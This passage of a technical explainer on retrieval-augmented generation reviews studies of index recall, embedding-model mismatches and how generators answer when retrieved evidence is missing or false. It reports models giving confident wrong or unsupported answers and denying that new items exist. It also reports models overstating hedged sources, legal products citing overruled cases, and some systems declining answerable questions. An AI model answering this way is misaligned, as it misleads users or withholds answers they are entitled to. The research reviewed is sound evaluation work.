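where θ is the angle between (x + μ)/2 − q and x − μ. Standard methods minimise only ‖x − μ‖, the gap between the passage and its stand-in, but the error also grows with the question's distance from the passage. In the handbook example, the right passage had a cosine of 0.82 with the "parental leave" question and 0.64 with the "baby leave" question, which correspond to distances of 0.60 and 0.85. If the gap is 0.1, the largest possible error rises from about 0.12 to 0.17. An error of 0.17 is worth 0.085 in cosine similarity, more than the 0.05 that separated the right passage from the top five. Indexes often recompute exact distances for their best candidates, but this can't recover a passage that the compressed distances have already excluded.

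Jaiswal and colleagues measured the effect on three leading indexes. On two text-to-image search datasets, text queries took roughly ten times as long as queries resembling the stored images to reach the same search recall. A deployed system usually has a fixed search effort, so its recall falls instead. To reduce the problem, the researchers added links to the graph using a sample of real queries 1–2% the size of the corpus. This raised recall by 4 to 10 points at the same speed on the image datasets, but made almost no difference on a third dataset, which matched short queries with web advertisements.

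The problem persists in newer indexes. *VIBE* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 implementations on 11 datasets whose queries resemble the stored embeddings and 8 whose queries don't. General-purpose indexes were much slower on the dissimilar queries. But the best of them beat the indexes designed for such queries on text and text-to-image search, perhaps partly because their software is more mature. The specialised indexes were clearly better only on data from the attention mechanism inside language models, where two standard graph indexes never reached an average recall of 50%.

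Much of this evidence comes from cross-modal search, where text and images occupy different regions of the same space. Only one of VIBE's eight datasets with unusual queries is ordinary text retrieval. The size of the effect may therefore differ in a company's document search, but the cause can be present there too. Questions are shorter than passages, and some embedding models add an instruction to questions only, so the two can occupy different regions even before anything changes. Questions also change over time. On the e-commerce platform that Hua and colleagues studied, about 10% of the queries in a later period lay far from the earlier ones.

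### Settings that suited the calibration queries

Operators usually set the search effort by raising L, or the number of clusters to open, until the average search recall on a set of calibration queries reaches a target. Loh and Lee checked what this procedure does for individual queries in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (November 2026). They tuned several indexes to an average recall of 0.99 with k = 100 and counted the test queries whose recall fell below 0.99.

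| Test queries | Calibration queries | Test queries below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the stored embeddings | Similar to the test queries | 5.0–19.2% |
| Real queries from another region | Stored embeddings | 51.4–99.6% |
| Real queries from another region | 1,000 other real queries | 4.5–18.7% |

The second row represents an operator who has no record of real questions and uses stored passages as practice questions. The third row shows that calibrating on real questions can remove most of the extra failures, though it includes only the cases that reached the average target. Two of the three datasets behind these rows involve searching for images with text, and the other, HotpotQA, consists of text questions.

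Recall below 0.99 can be a mild failure, such as a query finding 98 of its 100 neighbours, but some losses were severe. For one cluster index on image data, average recall at k = 10 dropped to 0.37, and 60% of the queries found fewer than half their neighbours.

Changes to the corpus can also make the index settings unsuitable. Loh and Lee tuned a cluster index on half of an image dataset, then updated it in five steps, each adding 10% of the data and deleting the oldest 10%. The share of queries below the target rose from 13.5% to 22.3% for the cluster index and from 11.1% to 16.7% for a graph index.

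Loh and Lee's index checks compact codes for the embeddings it would otherwise skip, so it can limit the probability of failure for each query, wherever it lies in the embedding space. This guarantee makes a single search take about 2.5 times as long as it would with HNSW tuned for average performance across queries.

### What a good average can hide

An average search recall of 0.9 could mean that every question gets nine of its ten nearest passages. It could also mean that most questions get all ten and a few get none. Wang and colleagues found something close to the second pattern when they tested DiskANN, a graph index, on MS MARCO:

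| Share of questions | Search recall@10 | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 76.6% | 1.00 | 0.766 |
| 18.6% | about 0.72 on average | 0.134 |
| 4.8% | 0 | 0 |
| **All questions** | | **0.90** |

The middle row follows from the other figures. Almost one question in twenty received none of its ten nearest passages. With ScaNN, a cluster index with the same average, this happened to only 0.9% of questions. Wang and colleagues examined failed searches in HNSW and found that the search had entered an unsuitable part of the graph and stopped there. Cluster indexes search several clusters, so they usually find at least some of the neighbours.

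Wang and colleagues therefore propose reporting the share of questions whose search recall reaches a minimum δ:

Robustness-δ@K = (questions with recall of at least δ) / (all questions)

With δ = 0.1, DiskANN scores 0.952 and ScaNN 0.991. The operator has to choose δ based on how many of the nearest passages the generator needs.

### Whether a missed neighbour changes the answer

Low search recall may not matter much to a RAG system if the passages it retrieves are nearly as good as the ones it misses. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, tested this on five datasets with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator. At the lowest recall tested, 0.4, passages ranked 11 to 16 replaced six of the ten nearest. On the three datasets with human-written reference answers, a language model's grades for the answers changed by less than 1%, and a measure of word-level similarity to the reference changed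 by at most 1.2%.

Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis propose judging an index by distance instead of by identity:

1/Ratio@k = k / Σ (distance of i-th returned passage / distance of i-th true neighbour)

This measure stayed above 0.93 throughout, which matches the stable answers far better than a fall in recall from 1.0 to 0.4.

Earlier evidence supports this. In *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024) lowered search recall@10 from 1.0 to 0.7 on Natural Questions, and the share of relevant passages retrieved in the top ten fell only from 27.8% to 24.5%. Most of the nearest neighbours were not labelled as relevant, so losing some of them had little effect. Removing relevant passages directly did much more harm to the answers. Loh and Lee also accept that a few missed neighbours do little damage in RAG, where the results are often interchangeable.

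But neighbours are interchangeable only if several of them support the answer. The handbook scores for "How many weeks of parental leave do I get?" illustrate the case where only one does, with k = 5 and distance defined as 1 minus cosine similarity.

| Passages the index misses | Search recall@5 | 1/Ratio@5 | Right passage retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick leave, annual leave, carer's leave | 0.4 | 0.91 | Yes |
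| Parental leave: number of weeks | 0.8 | 0.89 | No |

The first search has much lower recall but still retrieves the answer. The second misses the only passage that contains the number of weeks, and neither measure does much to indicate this.

The experiment by Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis also lowered recall in a way that real indexes may not. For every question, it kept 40% of the nearest passages and replaced the rest with the next nearest. DiskANN returned none of the nearest passages for the questions it failed on MS MARCO, and a search that stops in the wrong part of a graph can return passages much farther away. The experiment also used small corpora, with between 3,358 and 78,675 passages.

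In experiments with real indexes, search recall had some effect on answer accuracy. At the same average search recall of 0.9, Wang and colleagues measured an answer accuracy of 0.758 with ScaNN and 0.740 with DiskANN. Search recall was below 0.2 for 0.3% of questions with ScaNN and 2.6% with DiskANN. (These shares don't fit the DiskANN distribution above, so the settings probably differed.) DiskANN needed an average recall of 0.96 to match ScaNN's accuracy. *Accelerating Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) likewise found that reducing the search effort of a graph index made answers less accurate.

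These results are compatible. A moderate loss of neighbours spread over all questions may barely affect the average answer, but the same average loss concentrated on a few questions can leave those questions without evidence. Concentrated loss is a greater risk for a company whose policies each appear in one passage than for a search engine that finds the same fact on many pages.

### When questions and passages come from different models

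A retriever can also fail when an operator upgrades the model that embeds questions but keeps the index built with the old one, so that the questions and the stored passages are embedded by different models. This mismatch comes from the operator's mistake rather than a change in the world, and retrieval gets worse from the first question after the switch.

Training doesn't align one embedding model's coordinates with another's, so the third number in an embedding can mean different things in different models. In the earlier two-number example, the question was at (3, 4), the parental-leave passage at (4, 3) and the canteen passage at (4, −3). Suppose a new model is just as good but rotates every embedding 90 degrees clockwise, which moves the question to (4, −3) and the parental-leave passage to (3, −4). Their cosine is still 0.96. But if the index still holds the old embeddings, the new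 question embedding has a cosine of only 0.28 with the parental-leave passage and the maximum of 1 with the canteen passage.

In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) measured this mismatch on collections of a million texts by embedding the queries with the newer model MPNet and searching an index built with MiniLM. The results below are relative recall@10, where 1 matches the recall from using MPNet for both the queries and the index. The adapter column gives the best of three methods.

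| Old model → new model, dataset | No adapter | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM → MPNet, AG-News | 0.652 | 0.992 |
| MiniLM → MPNet, DBpedia | 0.589 | 0.990 |
| MiniLM → MPNet, Emotion | 0.723 | 0.984 |
| GloVe → MPNet, AG-News | 0.213 | 0.715 |

The last row is the most drastic case because GloVe is a much older and simpler method that averages fixed word embeddings. Even 0.213 is higher than one would expect from unrelated coordinates, since ten random picks from a million texts would score about 0.00001. MiniLM produces 384 numbers per text and MPNet produces 768, so some vectors must have been converted before the comparison. An unaligned system could score much lower than these figures.

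The adapter is a small function g that converts a new embedding of a question into an estimate of the old one:

g(new embedding) ≈ old embedding

Vejendla trained the adapter, g, by embedding 20,000 stored texts with both models and minimising the average squared error between g's output and the old embeddings. The simplest version only rotates the new embeddings, while the best adds a correction from a small neural network. It takes less than 10 microseconds per question. His claim that adapters reduce computation more than a hundredfold is less well supported, because it relies on an estimate of about 100 GPU-hours to re-embed and index a million texts, while another estimate in the same paper is 0.5 to 1 GPU-hour for the re-embedding.

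*When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang et al., November 2026) argues that adapters should be compared with the old model rather than the new one, because an operator can always keep using the old model for both questions and passages. In an upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, the share of relevant passages in the top ten rose from 0.8335 to 0.8805, so an adapter would have to reach 94.7% of the new model's recall to match the old one. A rotation reached 46.8%, and the best of five kinds of adapter reached 64%. Across 15 model changes, including upgrades, adapters beat the old model in only one, and by at most 0.0044.

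Vejendla used whole documents as test queries and checked whether the adapter found the same neighbours as the new model. Zhao and colleagues used real questions on their text data and counted relevant passages. These different tests may explain part of the difference in results, although Zhao and colleagues also trained adapters on real questions without closing the gap.

They also tested a method that avoids comparing embeddings from different models. The old model and index select 50 candidates for each question, then the new model embeds those passages and reranks them. In the upgrade to bge-base, this method's recall came within 0.0023 of the new model's after the new model had embedded 26.4% of the corpus. But embedding 50 passages while the user waits adds 31 to 187 milliseconds, or more if the processor is busy.

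None of these methods lets the operator retire the old index without re-embedding every passage. They only change when that work happens and how good retrieval is in the meantime. If the operator can wait for the new model's benefits, they can keep embedding questions with the old model, build the new index separately, and switch both together once it is complete.

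## What the answer looks like when the evidence is missing or wrong

When retrieval goes badly, the generator still has to write something.

### Five responses to bad retrieval

Suppose someone asks the leave assistant, "How many weeks of parental leave do I get?" after the allowance has risen to 16 weeks, and the retriever misses the passage with the new number. The generator can respond in five ways.

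| Response | Passages received | Answer | Grounded | Correct | What a user finds behind the citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | Sick leave only | "The documents I found don't give the number of weeks." | Makes no claim about leave | Gives no answer | No citation, or a page on sick leave |
| Answering correctly from memory | Sick leave only | "You get 16 weeks." | No | Yes | A page on sick leave |
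| Answering wrongly from memory | Sick leave only | "You get 20 weeks." | No | No | A page on sick leave |
| Completing a partial passage | "From 1 April 2026, parental leave rises for all staff" | "From 1 April 2026, parental leave rises to 18 weeks for all staff." | In part | In part | The date and the rise, but no number |
| Repeating a wrong passage | Old parental-leave page | "You get 12 weeks." | Yes | No | A page that grants 12 weeks |

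The generator could reproduce the 16-week rule from its training data only if the company had published the rule somewhere included in that data, such as a careers page. Otherwise a correct answer would be a lucky guess. When the documents are private, the generator is more likely to produce a number that is common at other companies.

Checking the citation helps more with some of these responses than with others. If the cited page is about sick leave, the user can see that the answer lacks support, but not whether it is right. The partial passage matches most of the answer, so a user who only skims it may not notice that the number is missing. If the assistant repeats the old page, the citation matches the answer, so checking it makes the wrong answer look correct.

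Declining to answer is the safest of the five because the user knows to look elsewhere, but it is still a failure if the handbook contains the answer and the retriever missed it.

### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates questions that the retrieved text can answer from those it can't. It defines the context as sufficient if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in that context.

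"Plausible" here means that A′ is the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, whether or not it is true. The old leave page is therefore sufficient context for "12 weeks", so the definition can identify missing evidence but not false or outdated evidence. If the retriever returns both the old and new pages and nothing shows which one applies, the context is contradictory and therefore insufficient. A start date for the new rule would make it sufficient.

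The definition lets a reader combine up to four facts, but not add a link the text lacks. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A second sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille establishes that he lives in France.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply this definition, after checking that it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 examples. They then tested models from 2024 on three sets of questions. One set, Musique, has questions that require combining several facts, and the supplied passages were insufficient for 55.4% of them.

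With sufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered most questions correctly, but when they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. With insufficient context, they declined more often and also gave more wrong answers, but they were still right 35–62% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. Some of these correct answers were to yes/no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In other cases, the passages contained part of the information needed and the model correctly supplied the rest. For example, one question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played on the television series *Married... with Children*. The passages named the film's actresses but not their television roles.

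Gemma 27B, a smaller open model, performed much worse. It answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context, according to *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary by two of the study's researchers. The difference between these rates may overstate the effect of the context, because the questions with insufficient context may have been harder to begin with.

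### Why more text can suppress a refusal

All three large models declined to answer less often when they received passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 84.1% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident, but they did not test this.

Fewer refusals are not harmful in themselves, since turning refusals into correct answers is the purpose of RAG. The results for two small models show the change from no passages to retrieved passages:

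| Model and question set | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Musique | 76.4% → 53.6% | 2.8% → 19.6% | 20.8% → 26.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotPotQA | 57.0% → 40.4% | 18.8% → 36.8% | 24.2% → 22.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Musique | 29.8% → 11.8% | 6.6% → 28.8% | 63.6% → 59.4% |
| Mistral 7B, HotPotQA | 7.6% → 9.2% | 32.0% → 46.6% | 60.4% → 44.2% |

Wrong answers increased in only one of the four cases. The harm comes from questions whose passages are on topic but don't contain the answer.

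When the retrieved passages are related to the question but don't answer it, they probably make the model more likely to give a specific answer than to refuse. The question about parental leave doesn't suggest a particular number by itself, but a page on sick leave adds several numbers of weeks and phrases such as "you are entitled to", which make a sentence with a number more likely. An instruction to answer from the search results can add to this effect because it implies that they contain the answer.

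Training can also discourage refusals. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 Musique questions that all came with an answer. Its refusals on the test questions fell from 53.6% to 31.4%, and its wrong answers rose from 26.8% to 39.4%. Mistral stopped refusing altogether. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the training answers with "I don't know", Llama's refusals rose only to 37–39% and Mistral's to at most about 2%.

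Retrieval can also make models more likely to respond that information is missing. For *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 300 questions about features added to Minecraft after March 2025. They gave 27 models access only to wiki pages from before that date, so the right response was that the information was missing. The models gave that response 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% of the time with five retrieved passages.

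The retrieved passages seem to have made it clear in some cases that information was missing. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The retrieved pages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, and Gemma 4 31B declined to answer because copper was not among them. Llama 3.3 70B, without any passages, answered 8 points, but the correct number is 4.

But further retrieval undid part of the improvement. When the models could request up to two more rounds, they reported that evidence was missing only 46.4% of the time, while accuracy on 700 answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B first declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then retrieved a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The extra rounds also came with a prompt to check whether the context was sufficient, so the extra retrieved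 text may not explain the whole drop. However, retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered the reporting rate, as did combining query rewriting with reranking.

These results conflict less with the earlier study than they appear to, because Joren and colleagues measured refusals over all questions, including those the passages answered, while *DeclineCraft* measured them only where declining was correct. Models seem to refuse more often when the passages clearly lack the answer, and less often when they contain a convincing substitute.

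The search tool can also affect how often a model declines to answer when the evidence is missing. Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, removed the supporting passages for 1,200 questions and had Qwen3.5-Plus search for the answers over several turns. With a hybrid of BM25 and dense retrieval, it declined 76.7% of the time, answered wrongly 12.8% of the time and answered correctly 10.5% of the time. With a keyword search that let it require or exclude particular words, it declined 82.8% of the time and answered wrongly 8.3% of the time. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the keyword search failing more clearly. A strict keyword search can return nothing, whereas dense retrieval always returns something similar.

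### Denying that something exists

Some answers look like careful refusals but still make an unsupported claim. Qwen3 32B's answer to the question about copper horse armour was that it was not a recognised item and would therefore provide 0 points. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro call this "premise denial" and do not count it as admitting missing knowledge, because an old wiki can't show that something doesn't exist now.

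The leave assistant could make the same mistake if the company introduced adoption leave after the last index update. It might reply "The company does not offer adoption leave" and cite an old page listing the company's types of leave. The list would look complete, so a user who checked it would probably believe the answer.

Recent model families such as Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next often responded this way. Larger models answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with admitting gaps. Without retrieval, extended reasoning before the answer lowered the rate at which models admitted gaps in 8 of 13 models and raised it in none.

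Training a model to decline can work, but the model may also decline many questions it should attempt. With retrieval, Trust-Align 3B, which was trained this way, declined 89.3% of the questions whose answers were missing from the wiki, compared with 35.7% for its base model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the questions the wiki could answer.

### Commercial products and gaps in their documents

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, compared three commercial RAG products in August 2026. They collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions and uploaded all 1,000 documents to each product. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these questions to see whether the products would decline to answer, and put each question to each product three times, which gave 54 trials per product.

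| Product and model | Declined | Correct without support | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45 | 6 | 3 |
| OpenAI file search, GPT-5.4 | 42 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini File Search, Gemini 3 Flash preview | 1 | 33 | 20 |

All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product declined most often. They disclose their affiliation and released their logs, and their product did not come first on the study's main score. OpenAI's and Google's products also received a prompt telling them to decline when the documents lacked the answer. CustomGPT.ai's product did not, which worked against it.

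With only 18 questions, the difference between CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI is too small to be meaningful, but both differ from Gemini by far more than chance would explain. These results apply to the configurations tested and not necessarily to the companies' best models. The researchers chose a Flash model for Gemini because of a usage limit, and they set reasoning to the minimum or turned it off in all three products.

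Across all 3,000 trials, Gemini declined about 4 times (the paper gives 2 elsewhere). Excluding the 18 questions, it gave 70 wrong answers, all with retrieved text attached. CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers, 98% of them with citations. OpenAI's product did not provide comparable data. These results show that the presence of a source reveals little about whether an answer is correct. They don't show that citations make errors more likely, because Gemini attached retrieved text to practically every answer, right or wrong. The researchers also recorded only whether sources were present, not whether they supported the answer.

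Declining also had a price. CustomGPT.ai declined 289 times on questions that the documents could answer, usually after its retrieval had returned no citations. Its overall accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 96.8% for Gemini and 94.8% for OpenAI. Which product is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and a refusal scores 0, then a system with probability p of being right should answer when

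p − k(1 − p) ≥ 0, or p ≥ k / (k + 1)

If a wrong answer loses four times as many points as a correct one gains, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. OpenAI came first on this kind of score at every penalty tested. Gemini came second when the penalty equalled the reward for a correct answer, and last when the penalty was nine times the reward. The score also penalised correct answers to the 18 questions because nothing in the documents supported those answers.

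The questions were about public facts, and 33 of Gemini's 53 attempted answers were still correct without support from the documents. With a private handbook, the same readiness to answer would probably produce a larger share of errors. Although do Rosario and colleagues also predict this, they did not test private documents.

### Filling in and strengthening partial passages

A single score for each answer can hide a mix of supported and unsupported claims, so Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, scored the parts of an answer separately. In one scenario, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires and whether a 70% average is enough. The reference material covers only some of these points.

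The pilot had 30 cases and tested two small models five times on each. When the prompt simply presented the text as reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts it did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. When Mohammadi added a sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to point out what it did not cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. Much of the gap-filling therefore came from the prompt rather than from an inability to notice the gap.

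Even with the instruction, some answers still made a stronger claim than the source. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". Similarly, if the handbook granted 16 weeks to "most staff", the leave assistant could tell a new employee on probation "You get 16 weeks". A user who checked the citation would find the right number and could easily miss the word "most".

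The rate of such errors is uncertain. With the instruction, one judge model flagged added or strengthened claims in 2% of the covered parts for Claude and 8% for Llama. A stronger judge flagged 17% and 19% in the same answers. Mohammadi's own labels, assigned without seeing the judges' labels, agreed with them on only 20 and 22 of 30 parts. The study is also small, and one person wrote both the test cases and the scoring rules.

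Telling a model to decline to answer is less useful when the evidence is present but wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, then placed that passage among four that did not contain the answer. According to Mohammadi's summary, instructions to abstain worked well on small models when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. An altered passage can meet the definition of sufficient context, so the model may have no reason to doubt it unless it already knows the right answer.

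### RAGStress: false documents do more damage than filler

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, published in October 2026, measured how different kinds of bad documents affect the same questions. They started with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and turned each of its 14,042 questions into a short reference article that states the correct option. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote 12 damaged versions of each article, with four types of damage at three levels of severity:

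- **Factual corruption** replaces the correct option with a plausible wrong one.
- **Contradiction** leaves the correct option in place but adds a statement that another one is right.
- **Numeric typos** change a digit but keep the letter of the correct option.
- **Off-topic filler** adds two or three irrelevant sentences. (The paper's main text describes the filler as replacing content, but its appendix makes clear that the correct answer stays in the document.)

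The test used 700 of the questions and 15 conditions: no retrieval, clean documents only, all versions mixed together, and each of the 12 types of damage separately. Every search returned five documents from the same index. With five models, this produced 52,500 answers. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over the three severity levels where they apply.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
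|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean documents | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Off-topic filler | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Numeric typos | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Factual corruption | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| All versions mixed | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

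With clean documents, the five models scored almost the same. With factually corrupted documents, scores in the individual conditions ranged from 25% to 76%, and every model did worse than with no documents at all. The severity of the factual corruption made little difference. Moderate contradictions, however, did more damage than subtle or obvious ones, reducing Sonnet 4 to 41.1% compared with about 56% for the other two. Claude 3 Haiku produced the severity levels and no human readers checked them, so people might not consider the "moderate" versions moderate.

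Accuracy without retrieval did not predict which models would resist false documents. Qwen3-32B scored 4.5 points higher than Opus 4.6 without documents but 45 points lower with factual corruption. Dividing each model's score under factual corruption by its score without retrieval roughly estimates how much of its own knowledge it kept using. The ratio is 95% for Opus 4.6, about 60–65% for Sonnet 4, R1 and Llama, and 36% for Qwen. By this measure, Llama resisted false documents about as well as Sonnet 4 did. Its score under factual corruption was lower mainly because it answered fewer questions correctly without retrieval. Five models are too few to establish a general pattern, and they ran on different services, which may account for part of the differences.

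Filler mostly lowered scores by less than two points, although the most obvious version lowered Llama's by 9.5. The answer was still in the document, so this doesn't show that missing evidence is harmless. *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. It tested models on combustion science, using passages from the right field that did not contain the answers. Average accuracy was 21.1%, slightly below the 23.35% the models achieved with no passages. The test included only questions that GPT-5 could not answer alone, so the models had little accuracy to lose. Still, missing evidence left accuracy close to where it was without passages, whereas the false documents in *RAGStress* lowered it well below that starting point.

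No model scored below 74% in the mixed condition, although about 79% of the retrieved documents had some damage. This is less reassuring than it seems, because seven of the 13 versions of each article still support only the correct option: the clean one, the three with typos and the three with filler. In a real corpus, the retriever may find only the wrong version. The tests with outdated documents showed that a single such passage can lead a model to answer incorrectly when it would otherwise have been right.

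The multiple-choice format limits what the results show about ordinary answers. A model gets no credit for declining or for pointing out a contradiction, so the test can't distinguish a model that would do either from one that accepts whatever it retrieves. The documents are synthetic and state the answer far more directly than most company pages do. One model generated all the damaged text, and two of the five models tested come from its family. MMLU questions have also probably appeared in the models' training data, so the models probably know these answers better than they would for new material. Yang, Ma and Du therefore present the benchmark as a way to compare systems and types of damage, not as a forecast of error rates in practice.

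### Mis-grounded answers in legal research products

Legal research is a good setting for studying citations, because lawyers have to rely on the sources and some of those sources are no longer valid. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial RAG products on 202 legal questions in spring 2024. They scored the answers by hand, using three categories for those that were correct:

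- **Grounded:** the key claims cite relevant legal documents that support them.
- **Misgrounded:** the key claims cite a source that does not support them or does not apply.
- **Ungrounded:** the key claims have no citation.

This definition of "grounded" is stricter than the usual one in computer science. If the retriever returns a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the generator summarises it accurately, the answer counts as misgrounded.

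Answers counted as hallucinated if they were either incorrect or misgrounded. Correct answers without citations counted as incomplete, along with refusals.

| Product | Accurate and grounded | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Practical Law's hallucination rate was low largely because it gave fewer complete answers. Among the complete answers, hallucinations made up about 21% for Lexis, 44% for Westlaw and nearly half for Practical Law.

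The headline figures combine false statements with correct statements that have the wrong source, so they don't show how common misgrounding is on its own. The researchers judged grounding only for correct answers, so the audit doesn't measure how often citations supported false ones. The results are also dated, because LexisNexis released a new version of its product after the tests. The rates don't represent everyday use even in 2024, because the questions were deliberately difficult.

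Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, which had overruled it. The citation was real and on the right subject, so a lawyer had to read the case to discover that it contradicted the answer. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, which a simple search can expose.

Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis, 34% of those from Practical Law and 20% of those from Westlaw. Errors in reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often though the retrieved documents seemed relevant. The categories overlap, and the researchers could not see exactly which text each generator received, so these shares are only estimates. Still, better retrieval alone would probably not have fixed Westlaw's product.

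Some of Westlaw's answers made claims based on overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that its database flagged as invalid. If so, the filter left the bad claim in place and removed the citation a user could have checked.

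## Why confidence does not fall when grounding fails

People who can't check every source tend to rely on how confident an answer sounds. Software can do the same by withholding answers with low confidence scores. Both approaches depend on confidence falling when retrieval fails, but it often doesn't fall.

### Three measures of confidence

The generator computes a probability for every token it writes. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for an answer of n tokens:

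perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | question, passages, earlier tokens))

The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. If every token has a probability of 0.8, perplexity is 1/0.8 = 1.25. Because the formula averages over tokens, one doubtful number can have little effect on the perplexity of a long answer. For example, if 19 of an answer's 20 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the number of weeks has a probability of 0.10, the perplexity is only 1.13.

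Agreement is the consistency of repeated answers to the same question. Software groups the answers by meaning and computes

disagreement = −Σ (share of answers in the group) × log(share of answers in the group)

Five answers that all mean "12 weeks" score 0. If one of the five means "16 weeks" instead, the score is 0.50. This measure works even when a commercial model's token probabilities are unavailable.

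Stated confidence is the number a model gives when a prompt asks how sure it is, as in "12 weeks, 90% confident". The model generates this number the same way as the rest of its text, so the number may not match the token probabilities.

Researchers often judge such measures by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a measure of uncertainty, this is the chance that a randomly chosen bad answer scores higher than a randomly chosen good one:

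AUROC = P(uncertainty of bad answer > uncertainty of good answer)

An AUROC of 1 means the measure ranks every bad answer as less certain than every good one, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Below 0.5, it tends to rank bad answers as more certain than good ones. "Bad" can mean wrong or unsupported, depending on the study.

### The argument that confidence should fall

The expectation that confidence will drop rests on three premises:

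1. An ungrounded answer lacks support in the retrieved passages.
2. A model that lacks support for an answer is uncertain about it.
3. This uncertainty shows in token probabilities, disagreement or stated confidence.

An ungrounded answer lacks support by definition, but many failures involve answers that do have support. When the leave assistant repeats "12 weeks" from the old handbook page, the passage fully backs the answer, so we can't expect doubt to arise from a lack of support. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *INTRYGUE* that their own uncertainty score has this limit. If the retriever returns a false passage and the model copies it faithfully, the score will indicate low uncertainty.

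A model that is confident after reading retrieved passages may have gained little of that confidence from them, because it can already be sure of an answer from parametric memory. A passage about something else may not change that. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) separates the two sources of confidence by comparing the model's uncertainty about an answer with and without the retrieved text. Its score reaches 1 only when the text makes the model completely certain of the answer.

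The third premise leaves out uncertainty in the retriever. For the question "How long is baby leave?", the five best passages in the handbook example scored between 0.69 and 0.73, so the scores gave little basis for choosing among them. The generator typically receives the passages without their scores, so none of the three measures can recover the uncertainty about which passages were right.

### When unsupported answers have lower perplexity

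Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, tested perplexity with four models of up to 14 billion parameters on two question sets, HotpotQA and SQuAD. Each model wrote normal answers from the retrieved passages, and other answers with one deliberate unsupported change, such as a different name, date or number. They then matched the two groups by word count so that length could not distinguish them.

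Perplexity separated the groups well, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.91 in all eight combinations of model and question set. Length alone scored at most 0.53.

They then gave the models only the top-ranked passage and labelled the unsupported answers that arose without any prompting. In two of the combinations, the ranking reversed:

| Model and question set | Passages | Unsupported answers out of 100 | AUROC of perplexity (95% interval) |
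|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, HotpotQA | 1 | 71 | 0.285 (0.180–0.400) |
| Gemma 3 4B, HotpotQA | 2 | 30 | 0.754 (0.644–0.852) |
| Qwen2.5 14B, SQuAD | 1 | 93 | 0.200 (0.069–0.398) |
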